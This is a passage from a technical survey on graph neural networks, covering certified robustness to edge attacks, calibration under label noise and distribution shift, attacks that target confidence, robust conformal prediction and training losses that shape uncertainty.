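Gosch and colleagues used a method called *sparse smoothing*, which runs the network on many random versions of the graph and predicts the class with the most votes. In a simple version, each random graph omits each edge with probability 0.6. If an attacker adds one edge, it is missing from 60% of the random graphs, and these have the same distribution as they would without the attack. A class with a vote share of $p$ on the clean graph therefore keeps a share of at least $0.6p$. If $p$ is 0.90, the share is at least 0.54, so the class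 still wins wherever the attacker adds the edge. If $p$ is 0.80, the lower bound is 0.48, so the method can't guarantee that the class wins, although a successful attack may not exist.

For three added edges, this limit shrinks to $0.22p$, which is too low to certify any prediction. The full method also adds each missing edge with probability 0.01, which makes a few extra edges less unusual. A vote share above about 99% is then enough to certify a prediction against three added edges. Computing vote shares exactly is infeasible, so the researchers estimated them from 100,000 random graphs, and the guarantee therefore holds with 95% confidence.

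The table gives accuracy in percent on CiteSeer for the voting version of each network. The last two columns count only predictions that are both correct and certified.

| Network and training | No attack | Any 3 edges added | Any 5 edges deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary | 38.3 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| GCN, adversarial | 35.3 | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| GPRGNN, ordinary | 56.2 | 44.1 | 46.1 |
| GPRGNN, adversarial | 72.3 | 69.1 | 69.8 |
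| Soft Median network, ordinary | 63.5 | 62.0 | 62.3 |

The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original network, and the vote can be much less accurate. Even without an attack, voting lowers the GCN's accuracy from 72.0% to 38.3%, because adding 1% of the missing edges gives every node in a graph of 2,000 about 20 random neighbours. The certified budgets are far smaller than those in the attack tests, which allow changes across the whole test set. A network that ignores the edges is certified against every edge change, so certified accuracy is impressive only if it exceeds the accuracy achievable from the features alone.

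### The price in accuracy and computing time

People widely expect adversarial training to reduce accuracy on clean images, but the evidence on graphs is mixed. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that more accurate defences also tended to be more robust. Adversarial training lowered GPRGNN's clean accuracy by at most half a point on CiteSeer and Cora-ML under the local limits, and on PubMed its accuracy rose. The hardened intrusion detectors had slightly better average F1 scores than the ordinary ones, although precision for one botnet fell from 0.979 to 0.947.

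Results were worse on heterophilic graphs such as Squirrel, where GPRGNN lost about two points. Yang and colleagues found that an older method of adversarial training on edges reduced a GCN's clean accuracy from 82.1% to 72.4% on Penn94, a friendship network, and from 50.7% to 39.0% on Squirrel. PerturbEmbedding raised clean accuracy on both datasets.

Training time rises with the number of attack steps. Gosch and colleagues use 20 steps per weight update, and each step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so an update takes roughly 20 times as much computation as in ordinary training. On Arxiv, an epoch took about 10 seconds and less than 20 GB of memory, whereas an earlier method that stores every pair of nodes would have needed terabytes. FLAG needs only three passes per update, and rerouting benign connections needs no attack steps. The 100,000 runs needed for a certificate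 happen after training, so they don't add to training time.

### How large a budget is realistic

With only a global budget of 5% of the edges, an attacker can concentrate the changes and replace a node's whole neighbourhood. On Cora-ML, Gosch and colleagues count this budget as 798 changes (about 400 if each edge between two papers counts once), while most papers there have fewer than three neighbours. They found that many successful attacks changed more edges at a node than it originally had. They argue that such changes often alter what the correct label should be, in which case a network that keeps its old prediction is not being robust. Training against these changes also makes a network rely less on the graph. On a small social network, GPRGNN almost ignored the edges when trained with only a global budget, but still used them when trained with a local budget, which limits the changes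 at each node.

Their local limit, half the node's degree rounded down, is also weak because it gives the most protection in the test to the nodes whose predictions are easiest to change. It allows 15 changes at a node with 30 neighbours, one at a node with three and none at a node with one. A fraudster with a new account has no such limit and can double the account's links in a day. Mujkanovic and colleagues, by contrast, allow an attack on a single node to change up to twice as many edges as the node has.

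The choice of attack budget for testing changes which network looks best. Under attacks with both limits, GPRGNN scored 70.1% on CiteSeer after training with both limits and 68.5% after training with only the global limit. Under attacks with only the global limit, the network trained with both limits scored 60.9%, and the one trained with only the global limit scored 64.3%.

Neither limit describes what most attackers control. The intruder in the study by Galli and colleagues, like the fraudsters described earlier, can add links but cannot delete other people's. For such attackers, a defender could define $\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{G})$ as the graphs in which a few accounts add links of their own, and limit the number of accounts instead of the percentage of edges.

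## How uncertainty estimates hold up under noise, shift and attack

Calibrators and conformal thresholds are fitted on labelled nodes held out from training. Most of the tests described so far used correct labels from the same graph on which the network was later evaluated. In practice the held-out labels may be wrong, the graph may change after calibration, or someone may tamper with it.

### Calibrating on wrong labels

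Suppose a network is right on 90% of a group of papers, and annotators flip 20% of the held-out labels at random between two classes. A prediction matches the recorded label if the prediction is right and the label intact, or if the prediction is wrong and the label flipped. The measured accuracy is therefore

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

If the network's confidence on these papers was 0.90, it needed no correction. Temperature scaling will still set the temperature to about 2.1 and cut the confidence to 0.74. With these random label errors, even a network that is always right would appear to be right only 80% of the time, so calibrating against the labels makes the network under-confident.

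This is a problem for GNNs because shallow GCNs already tend to be under-confident. In the earlier example of 100 papers, the network had a confidence of 0.90 on a group where it was right 95% of the time. With 20% of the labels flipped, its accuracy there would appear to be 77%, and the best temperature would appear to be 1.8 instead of 0.75. The calibrator would lower the confidence to 0.77 when it should have raised it to 0.95.

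If the error rate $\varepsilon$ is known, one can undo the bias. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, gives the measured accuracy $\tilde{A}$ for $K$ classes when errors are spread evenly over the other classes, and solves for the true accuracy $A$:

$$\tilde{A} = (1-\varepsilon)A + \frac{\varepsilon}{K-1}(1-A), \qquad A = \frac{\tilde{A}-\varepsilon/(K-1)}{1-\varepsilon-\varepsilon/(K-1)}$$

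In the example, $A = (0.74-0.2)/(0.8-0.2) = 0.90$. Penso applies this correction in every confidence bin and chooses the temperature that minimises the resulting ECE. This problem is easier than training on noisy labels because the method needs only the average error rate, not a list of the wrong labels.

The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of one image classifier on three medical image datasets, with 20% of the held-out labels changed and the error rate known.

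| Images | No calibration | Correct labels | Noisy labels | Noisy labels, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.045 | 0.014 | 0.118 | 0.013 |
| Skin lesions | 0.017 | 0.006 | 0.165 | 0.014 |
| Colon tissue | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.129 | 0.025 |

Temperature scaling on noisy labels was worse than no calibration in eight of the nine combinations of three architectures and these three data sets. The same arithmetic applies to graphs, but the correction may work less well there because the held-out sets can be much smaller. Dividing by 0.6 enlarges the sampling error by two thirds, and a graph like Cora may have 134 held-out nodes, whereas Penso had at least 1,000 held-out images.

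The error rate is also hard to estimate when one class dominates. In the full chest X-ray data, over 60% of the images show no finding, and fraud data are often at least as unbalanced. Penso estimated the transition matrix during training on the X-ray data. With 5% noise, the correction based on that estimate gave a worse ECE (0.129) than plain temperature scaling on the same noisy labels (0.057).

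The formula also assumes that, within a class, annotators don't make mistakes on the same items as the network. If they do, the bias can reverse. Suppose the network is right on 90% of papers and the annotators make the same mistakes as the network on the other 10%. The measured accuracy is then 100%, and the calibrator raises the network's confidence. The language-model labelling errors in the BeGIN benchmark could well have this effect, because they are concentrated on plausible wrong classes.

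A more flexible calibrator does not protect against unreliable labels. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) studied images and texts on which annotators disagree, and calibrated against the majority vote. The most flexible method, which fits a full matrix of adjustments between classes, did consistently worse than a single temperature. This gives some reason to expect that node-wise temperatures fitted to noisy labels will also calibrate poorly, though nobody seems to have tested it.

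When label errors are random, conformal prediction produces larger sets, which contain the true label more often than the target rate. Suppose there are 99 calibration nodes, two classes and a very accurate network, and 20 of the calibration labels are wrong. Those 20 labels have the 20 highest scores, so the threshold for 90% coverage, the 90th smallest score, falls in the middle of them. About half of new nodes will get both labels, and nearly every set will contain the true one.

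### The calibration slope

Under distribution shift, the held-out labels may be perfect and still describe the wrong graph. In *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, Bahi works out the resulting error for a simple case. There are two equally common classes, written $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each node has a feature equal to $yr$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the ratio $\rho = r^2/\sigma^2$ is the signal-to-noise ratio. Each of a node's $d$ neighbours shares its class with probability $h$, the homophily. The network averages the neighbours' features and multiplies the average by a learned weight $a$ to get $\delta$, the difference between the two logits. The derivation for a node of class +1 goes as follows:

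1. A neighbour's feature is centred on $r$ with probability $h$ and on $-r$ otherwise. Its mean is $(2h-1)r$ and its variance is $4h(1-h)r^2+\sigma^2$.
2. Averaging over $d$ neighbours keeps the mean and divides the variance by $d$. With many neighbours, $\delta$ is roughly normal, with mean $m = a(2h-1)r$ and variance $s^2 = a^2(4h(1-h)r^2+\sigma^2)/d$. For a node of class −1, the mean is $-m$.
3. Suppose the network outputs $\delta = t$, where $t$ is positive, so that it predicts +1. The log of the odds that it is right is the difference between the logs of the two normal densities, $\frac{(t+m)^2-(t-m)^2}{2s^2} = \frac{2mt}{s^2}$.

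The network's confidence and its actual accuracy are therefore

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa t}}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{2m}{s^2}$$

The number $\kappa$ is the *calibration slope*. The network is calibrated if $\kappa = 1$, over-confident if $\kappa$ is smaller and under-confident if it is larger. If someone calibrated the network on a graph with homophily $h_s$, the slope there is 1, which fixes $a$. Dividing the slope at a new homophily $h_t$ by the slope at $h_s$ removes $a$, $r$ and $d$:

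$$\kappa = \frac{2h_t-1}{2h_s-1}\times\frac{1+4\rho\,h_s(1-h_s)}{1+4\rho\,h_t(1-h_t)}$$

If homophily falls from 0.8 to 0.6 with $\rho = 1$, the slope is $(0.2 \times 1.64)/(0.6 \times 1.96) = 0.28$. It is below 1 mostly because the signal $2h-1$ shrinks to a third, while the variance grows by only a fifth. The model still assigns 88% confidence to predictions with a logit difference of 2, but only 64% of them are now correct.

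Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ changes the confidence to $1/(1+e^{-t/T})$, which equals the accuracy for every $t$ if $T = 1/\kappa$, here about 3.6. One temperature therefore corrects every node as long as all nodes have the same slope, and node-wise temperatures could not improve on it. Node-wise temperatures could help if half the nodes kept a homophily of 0.8 and the other half fell to 0.6, because the correct temperatures would then be 1 and 3.6.

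The table shows other changes from the same starting point ($h_s = 0.8$, $\rho = 1$).

| Change | Slope | Best temperature | Accuracy at a stated 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homophily rises to 0.9 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 96% |
| Homophily falls to 0.6 | 0.28 | 3.6 | 64% |
| Variance of feature noise doubles | 0.62 | 1.6 | 78% |
| Half as many neighbours | 0.50 | 2 | 73% |
| Homophily falls to 0.5 | 0 | infinite | 50% |
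| Homophily falls to 0.4 | −0.28 | none | 36% |

In the last row, the neighbours mislead the network, so its predictions are right less than half the time, and they are wrong more often when its confidence is higher. A positive temperature can lower confidence only towards 50%, which is still too high. Setting $T = 1/\kappa = -3.6$ would give correct probabilities, but it would not count as calibration because it would also swap every predicted class. A GCN still works at slightly lower homophily because it also counts each node's own features. Its signal vanishes at $h = (1-1/d)/2$, which is 0.475 with 20 neighbours.

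The row for half as many neighbours goes beyond the paper, which describes the slope as independent of degree. That holds only if nodes have the same number of neighbours before and after the shift. Since $s^2$ contains $1/d$, the slope is proportional to the degree $d$, so a node with 40 neighbours has twice the slope of one with 20. Degrees vary widely in real graphs, so the nodes would rarely all share one slope even before a shift.

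In simulations of this model, the predicted temperature differed from the best one by 0.11 on average. Close agreement is expected when the simulated graphs satisfy the theory's assumptions, so the tests on real graphs are more informative.

### One temperature, if someone has the labels

Bahi added noise to the features of five real graphs and compared three ways of setting a single temperature: using labels from before the shift, using no labels from the shifted graph, and using the shifted graph's true labels. The classifier was a logistic regression on features averaged over several distances, so it was close to the linear network in the theory. The table gives the ECE.

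| Graph | Homophily | No calibration | Label-free | Labels from before | Labels from after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-Empire | 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.200 | 0.206 | 0.022 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 0.38 | 0.085 | 0.432 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| Tolokers | 0.59 | 0.132 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.015 |
| Minesweeper | 0.68 | 0.123 | 0.128 | 0.072 | 0.020 |
| Questions | 0.84 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

A single temperature, fitted with labels from the shifted graph, was enough to calibrate the network in every case. It also kept the expected calibration error (ECE) at or below 0.03 after Bahi rewired up to 75% of the edges. The theory predicts that extra feature noise can only push a network towards over-confidence, and the results on all five graphs matched this. On Roman-Empire, confidence rose from 7 points below accuracy to 57 points above it as the noise increased.

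The label-free method, STAC, was worse than no calibration on all five. It estimates the network's accuracy once from the share of nodes whose confidence exceeds a threshold set before the shift, and again from how often predictions stay the same after small changes to the features and edges. It then picks the temperature at which the mean confidence equals the lower estimate. The second estimate can be too high because predictions can stay the same and still be wrong. On Amazon-Ratings, the lower estimate was 0.81 and the true accuracy was 0.38. This put the mean confidence 0.43 above the true accuracy, so the ECE was at least 0.43.

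On synthetic graphs with noisier features, STAC halved the ECE from 0.203 to 0.100, so its failure appears only on real data. Labelling a random sample of nodes from the new graph looks like a better use of effort. With 100 labels, the estimated accuracy has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, far smaller than the 43-point error on Amazon-Ratings.

### Training with random anchors

Another approach trains the network so that its confidence falls by itself on unfamiliar data. *Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (Trivedi, Heimann and colleagues, 2024) does this with G-ΔUQ, which imitates an ensemble with a single network. For each node with features $x$, G-ΔUQ draws a random *anchor* $c$ from a normal distribution fitted to the training features. The network receives the pair $(x-c,\ c)$ in place of $x$. For example, a feature of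 2 may appear as (1.5, 0.5) in one training step and as (3, −1) in another, always with the same label.

The network should learn to give the same answer for every anchor, but it can learn this only for inputs like those in training. At test time, G-ΔUQ makes ten predictions with different anchors and takes their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The final prediction is $\mu(1-\sigma)$, so a mean of 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.20 becomes 0.72. When classifying whole graphs, the method can apply the anchors after the readout step, so only the final classifier needs retraining.

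Trivedi and colleagues tested G-ΔUQ on a version of Cora split by node degree. When the relation between inputs and labels changed (concept shift), the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.307 with ordinary training and 0.130 with G-ΔUQ. When only the inputs changed (covariate shift), the ECE was 0.348 with ordinary training and 0.141 with G-ΔUQ. Accuracy rose slightly with G-ΔUQ, from 58% to 60% under concept shift and from 47% to 52% under covariate shift.

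They also turned images of digits into graphs and rotated the test images to increase the shift gradually. Between 10 and 40 degrees of rotation, the ECE of an ordinary message-passing network rose from 0.059 to 0.245. With G-ΔUQ it rose from 0.029 to 0.162, so the method slows the loss of calibration but doesn't stop it. A graph transformer, which is a more expressive architecture, was no better calibrated than the message-passing network at 40 degrees, with an ECE of 0.273.

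The gains were smaller on other data. On graphs built from sentences, the ECE fell by about 0.01 or less, and on one synthetic task it rose from 0.329 to 0.342, well within the variation between runs. Better calibration did not always improve OOD detection. The fully retrained version was worse than the ordinary network at recognising shifted graphs in four of eight tests.

Adding a calibrator fitted on labels from before the shift can lower or raise calibration error, and there is no way to know in advance which it will do. Under covariate shift on Cora, a method that fits a smooth curve from confidence to accuracy reduced G-ΔUQ's ECE from 0.141 to 0.098, while GATS, which uses a separate temperature for each node, raised it to 0.308. With ordinary training instead of G-ΔUQ, GATS lowered the ECE from 0.348 to 0.211.

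G-ΔUQ needs no labels from the new graph, unlike the temperature that worked on Bahi's five graphs. Its remaining error on Cora is several times larger than the error on those graphs, although the data sets and shifts differ. The factor $1-\sigma$ can only lower a prediction, so it can reduce the over-confidence that noisier features cause but not correct the under-confidence that rising homophily causes in the slope model.

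### Attacks on confidence alone

An attacker may prefer to change only the network's confidence and leave the predicted class alone, because a drop in accuracy would alert the operator, whereas wrong confidences can go unnoticed. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two such attacks in fraud detection. A fraudster already misclassified as honest can link to trusted accounts to raise the network's confidence in that error and avoid a manual check. A fraudster who has been correctly classified can link to a mixture of accounts to lower the fraud score from, say, 99% to 60%, which may be too low for automatic action.

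Adding a single edge can change a model's confidence in a prediction. Among the four diabetes papers, adding the edge A–C lowers the confidence for paper A from 0.93 to 0.70 but does not change its predicted class.

Dang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the trained network and can change only edges at the target node. They attacked GCNs after calibration, mostly to lower confidence. The table gives the ECE before and after the attack. Vector scaling adjusts each class's logits separately, matrix scaling also mixes logits across classes, and DCGC changes edge weights so that informative edges count for more.

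| Calibrator | Cora | CoraML | PubMed | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature | 0.045 → 0.089 | 0.016 → 0.069 | 0.055 → 0.135 | 0.047 → 0.100 |
| Vector scaling | 0.029 → 0.091 | 0.016 → 0.059 | 0.042 → 0.145 | 0.040 → 0.082 |
| Matrix scaling | 0.052 → 0.073 | 0.023 → 0.049 | 0.010 → 0.135 | 0.032 → 0.086 |
| CaGCN | 0.019 → 0.108 | 0.019 → 0.095 | 0.130 → 0.152 | 0.034 → 0.113 |
| DCGC | 0.047 → 0.028 | 0.018 → 0.030 | 0.055 → 0.065 | 0.054 → 0.058 |

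DCGC's ECE barely changes, and on Cora it falls. Dang and colleagues conclude that calibrators which use the graph are more robust, but CaGCN also uses the graph and had the largest increase in ECE on three of the four data sets. A likelier explanation is that DCGC gives the attacker's edges little weight. If so, an attack that accounts for this reweighting might do better. Dang and colleagues do not report an attack tailored to DCGC, and such adaptive attacks have removed much of the apparent robustness of earlier defences.

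The attack that raises confidence had smaller effects. With one temperature, ECE on Cora rose from 0.045 to 0.070. For CaGCN on PubMed, ECE fell from 0.130 to 0.088, probably because the network was already under-confident. The attacker still controlled the confidences, so a lower ECE does not mean an attack failed.

### The most an attack can do to the ECE

The definition of the ECE gives a limit for each attack. If an attacker could push every confidence down to $1/K$, just high enough to keep the predicted class, all predictions would fall into one bin with accuracy acc. If the attacker could push every confidence up to 1, they would again share one bin. The limits are

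$$\text{ECE}_{\text{under}} = \text{acc} - \frac{1}{K}, \qquad \text{ECE}_{\text{over}} = 1 - \text{acc}$$

For a network with seven classes and an accuracy of 0.87, the gap between average confidence and accuracy can reach 0.73 if confidence is lowered, but only 0.13 if it is raised. Lowering confidence can do more damage to an accurate network because most of its predictions should have high confidence.

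*The Confidence Trap* has the same first formula but gives the second as $[(K-2)\,\text{acc}+1]/K$, or 0.76 in this example. The second formula cannot be the standard ECE, because it gives an error of $(K-1)/K$ for a network that is always right with a confidence of 1, and such a network is perfectly calibrated.

The proof uses a *class-wise* ECE, which compares the probability given to each class with the share of nodes that belong to it, and averages the gaps over the classes. But its error for class $k$ counts nodes correctly assigned to other classes as if they belonged to $k$. Under the stated definition, each wrong prediction adds to the error of two classes, the true one and the predicted one, so the limit is $2(1-\text{acc})/K$, or 0.04 in the example. Dang and colleagues infer from their formulas that more accurate networks are more vulnerable to both attacks, but such networks are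 less vulnerable to forced over-confidence.

Because the reported ECE is class-wise, the attack's effect on the confidence that users see may also be several times larger than the ECEs in the table. In a separate test on 100 nodes, the attack lowered confidence by 0.36 on average. If those nodes had been well calibrated, their standard ECE would have risen by about as much, but no ECE reported for any calibrator exceeds 0.17. Averaging over classes would explain the difference. With seven classes, a gap of 0.32 between accuracy and confidence, balanced by small excesses in the other six classes, gives a class-wise ECE of 2 × 0.32/7 = 0.09, about the figure for one temperature on Cora.

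### Coverage on a tampered graph

Conformal prediction's guarantee assumes that calibration and test nodes are exchangeable, and an attacker who alters one of them breaks that assumption. Huang and colleagues left robustness to future work when they introduced CF-GNN. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) restores the guarantee for any change within a stated budget.

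If the attacker alters only the test input, their method finds the lowest score each label could have had before the change, and keeps the label if that score is at most the threshold $\tau$. The clean input is one of the possibilities considered, so the set still contains every label it would have had without the attack, and coverage still meets the target, such as 90%. For example, if the threshold is 0.75 and no permitted change can move a score by more than 0.10, the set keeps labels with scores up to 0.85. This lowers the minimum probability for a label from 0.25 to 0.15. For a paper with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the set grows from one label to two.

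Finding out how far a score can move is difficult because a neural network's output may change abruptly. Zargarbashi and colleagues average each score over 10,000 random alterations of the input, much as sparse smoothing averages votes, and then bound the change in the average. Using the whole distribution of these random scores, rather than only their mean as earlier work did, gives tighter bounds and smaller prediction sets, including for a GCN on Cora-ML.

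An attacker can also tamper with the calibration data. In the example with 99 calibration nodes, changing two labels so that two high scores become low lowers the threshold from the 90th smallest score to what was the 88th. A defender who expects up to two such changes can use the 92nd smallest score instead. Zargarbashi and colleagues find the most cautious threshold by solving an optimisation problem that also accounts for the scores each node could have had. The table shows their results on images from ten classes.

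| Labels changed | Coverage, ordinary | Coverage, robust | Set size, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 1.41 |
| 1 | 87.2% | 90.0% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 85.9% | 90.1% | 1.62 |

Robust prediction sets stay small when they protect against a few wrong labels, but they grow when the attacker has a larger budget. When the attacker could alter the features of three calibration images, the sets had 1.8 labels on average. When the attacker could alter all the calibration images by the same amount, the sets had 7.3 of the ten labels on average, with 99.6% coverage.

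Graphs make it harder to set the budget. *EvA* (2025) points out that calibration and test nodes exchange information through message passing. In a two-layer network, one new edge at a test node can change the scores of calibration nodes up to two steps away, and an edge to a well-connected node may affect many of them. The defender then has to combine the protections for test inputs and calibration data, and count every calibration node that the edge could affect.

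The guarantee covers only whether the prediction set contains the true label. An attacker who wants to create work rather than errors can still enlarge the sets until they include every class and a person has to decide.

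## Training objectives that shape uncertainty, and uncertainty that guides training

Calibrators and conformal thresholds correct a network's confidence after training. A suitable training objective can instead make that confidence more accurate from the start. Uncertainty estimates can also guide training by helping to determine which nodes and labels the network learns from.

### Losses that raise confidence

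Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, yet shallow GNNs trained on it usually end up under-confident on new nodes. *GCL* (2022) introduced the graph calibration loss, which gives more weight to training nodes that the network already predicts with high confidence. The *inverse focal loss* works in a similar way and has a simple formula:

$$-(1+p)^{\gamma}\ln p$$

where $p$ is the probability of the labelled class. With $\gamma = 1$ this equals $-\ln p - p\ln p$, which is the cross-entropy plus the labelled class's term in the entropy. *GCL* likewise describes its loss as adding an entropy penalty. The ordinary *focal loss*, $-(1-p)^{\gamma}\ln p$, does the opposite and gives confident examples less weight.

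The table compares the three losses for two classes with $\gamma = 1$. The last column shows the predicted probability that minimizes the average loss when the true probability is 0.80.

| Loss | Gradient at $p = 0.60$ | Gradient at $p = 0.90$ | Lowest at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Inverse focal | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.89 |

Neither focal loss nor its inverse is a proper scoring rule. The inverse loss pushes confidence above the true probability, so it helps only if the network would otherwise be under-confident. This may explain why researchers have reported better calibration from both losses, a result that *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) calls surprising. Over-confident image classifiers need the ordinary loss, while under-confident GNNs need the inverse. *AdaFocal* (2022) found that the best $\gamma$ for one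 image classifier also differed between confidence levels, so it adapts $\gamma$ and uses the inverse loss where the ordinary one leaves the network under-confident.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *On Calibration of Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification*, add a term meant to keep each node's confidence $\hat{p}_i$ close to the accuracy of its confidence bin:

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} - (1-\alpha)\sum_i \text{acc}(B_i)\ln\hat{p}_i$$

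As written, the second term does not do this, because it has no counterpart for the share of wrong predictions. It is therefore lowest at a confidence of 1, whatever the bin's accuracy. It still helped on networks that were badly under-confident. The ECE fell in all six tests, for example from 23.5% to 14.9% for a GCN on Cora and from 17.3% to 5.3% for a GAT, while accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.

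A third method, label smoothing, replaces the targets 1 and 0 with less extreme values, such as 0.95 and 0.05, to reduce over-confidence. Wang and colleagues, who linked under-confidence to too little message passing, also allow negative smoothing, which gives targets such as 1.05 and −0.05. Their method, AU-LS, adjusts the amount of smoothing during training. With two classes, the targets 1.05 and −0.05 give exactly the same loss as backward correction for a label error rate of 4.5%. Negative smoothing therefore has the same weakness as backward correction, a loss that falls without limit as the network becomes more certain.

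Fang and colleagues retested the graph calibration loss and Liu and colleagues' loss on eight data sets. The table gives a GCN's ECE, in percent, on four of them.

| Training | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.1 | 8.3 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Graph calibration loss | 6.3 | 8.8 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Loss of Liu and colleagues | 7.0 | 9.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Cross-entropy, then one temperature | 3.9 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

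The losses helped on PubMed and Computers but not on Cora or CiteSeer, where the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The loss of Liu and colleagues also lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on PubMed and 1.6 on Computers. Fang and colleagues suggest that these losses have little effect because the network is already confident about its training nodes, which are the only nodes a loss can act on. A temperature fitted on held-out nodes does not have this problem.

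The ROC-AUC of confidence on Cora was 0.839 with and without the graph calibration loss, so the loss did not change how well confidence ranked errors. They also argue that an entropy penalty should raise the confidence of wrong predictions more than that of correct ones, but their results do not show this.

*Enhance GNNs with Reliable Confidence Estimation via Adversarial Calibration Learning* (2025) adds that most calibration methods optimise a measure for the whole graph, which can leave certain classes or high-degree nodes badly calibrated.

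### Weight decay in the final layer

Huang and colleagues trace part of the under-confidence to *weight decay*, a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|^2$ that discourages large weights. For one node with final-layer representation $h$, a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the final weights to

$$W' = (1-\eta\lambda)\,W - \eta\,h\,(p-y)^{\top}$$

where $p$ holds the predicted probabilities and $y$ the label. The factor $1-\eta\lambda$ shrinks the logits, just as a temperature of $1/(1-\eta\lambda)$ would. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0005, this temperature is about 1.000005. Even 200 such steps multiply to only 1.001, and the second part of each step can undo the shrinkage. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, while Huang and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the gradients.

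Their result for the end of training is more convincing. The final weights stop changing when the two parts balance, which for class $k$ means

$$w_k = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_v (y_{v,k}-p_{v,k})\,h_v$$

where the sum runs over the training nodes. If the network fitted every label perfectly, the right-hand side would be zero and so would the weights. Weight decay therefore forces the network to leave some gap between its probabilities and the labels, and a smaller $\lambda$ allows a smaller gap.

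The weights grow more slowly than $1/\lambda$, because the gaps between the labels and the predicted probabilities shrink as the weights grow. In a two-class network with one weight $w$ and one training node whose representation is 1, the logits differ by $w$, and $\lambda w = 1-p$ at the optimum, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the node's correct class. If $\lambda$ falls from 0.0005 to 0.0001, $1/\lambda$ grows fivefold, but $w$ rises by only 24%, from 5.83 to 7.23. For a test node with a representation of 0.2, confidence rises from 0.76 to 0.81.

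This argument doesn't involve graphs, so it applies equally to image classifiers, which are often over-confident even though they are commonly trained with weight decay. It shows how to raise a GNN's confidence but doesn't explain why GNNs in particular are under-confident.

SCAR, Huang and colleagues' method, reduces weight decay only in the final layer. On Cora, changing it in every layer calibrated the network less well and lowered accuracy. After training, SCAR also moves each test node's representation slightly towards the weights $w_k$ of its predicted class, and further if the node has no neighbour in the training set. This step raises confidence in both correct and wrong predictions. The table shows results, in percent, for a GCN with 20 labels per class.

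| Data set | ECE, ordinary | ECE, one temperature | ECE, AU-LS | ECE, SCAR | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, AU-LS | Accuracy, SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 13.5 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 82.0 |
| CiteSeer | 12.5 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 71.7 | 65.7 | 71.6 |
| PubMed | 5.9 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 3.8 | 79.5 | 76.7 | 79.6 |
| CoraFull | 19.9 | 10.3 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 62.0 | 61.6 | 64.2 |

SCAR had the lowest ECE on all four networks and also cut ECE from 13.8% to 7.3% on the heterophilic graph Chameleon. Across both architectures and three label rates, accuracy rose in 18 of 24 comparisons and never fell by more than half a point. The largest gains were on CoraFull. AU-LS did worse here than in the paper that introduced it, which reported an ECE of 3.8% on PubMed.

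The PubMed result is hard to attribute to weight decay alone. SCAR reduced the decay on PubMed only from 0.0005 to 0.0004, which in the one-node example would raise the logits by 3% and change a confidence by about one point at most. The second step moved representations at most five millionths of the way toward the class weights. Yet the ECE fell by two points, so other settings may have contributed. SCAR's decay must also be chosen separately for each data set, and measuring the ECE of each candidate requires held-out labels, as temperature scaling does.

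### Training for smaller prediction sets

CF-GNN, described earlier, trains a second GNN to make the prediction sets smaller. The obstacle is that set size is a count. A slight change in a score usually leaves the count the same, which gives a gradient of zero. The method therefore replaces the count with a smooth version:

$$\text{size}(v) \approx \sum_y \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\tau - s(v,y)}{T}\right)$$

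where $s(v,y)$ is the score of label $y$, $\tau$ is the threshold and $T$ controls the smoothing. Take a paper with scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 and a threshold of 0.75. Its set has two labels. With $T = 0.1$ the three terms are 0.92, 0.82 and 0.18, so the smooth size is 1.92. The gradient is largest for the labels near the threshold, and training can shrink the set by raising the second label's score to just above 0.75.

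If the second label is the true one, this change leaves it out of the prediction set. To account for this, the method recomputes the threshold at every training step from a mock calibration set. When training raises the scores of many true labels in the calibration set, the threshold rises and all the prediction sets grow.

This objective rewards small sets on average, so it may widen the gap in coverage between easy and difficult nodes. Wang and colleagues mention that using a Bayesian GNN with a *tempered* posterior can also make the sets smaller. Tempering adjusts the weight of the data relative to the prior.

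### Training on examples of unfamiliar nodes

Energy scores detect unfamiliar nodes only if those nodes happen to get high energy. Cross-entropy does not ensure this, because it ignores the overall level of the logits, on which the energy depends. *Outlier exposure* uses examples of unfamiliar nodes to settle what cross-entropy leaves open. It adds a penalty with two chosen limits:

$$\beta\left[\max(0,\,E_{\text{in}}-m_{\text{in}})^2+\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E_{\text{out}})^2\right]$$

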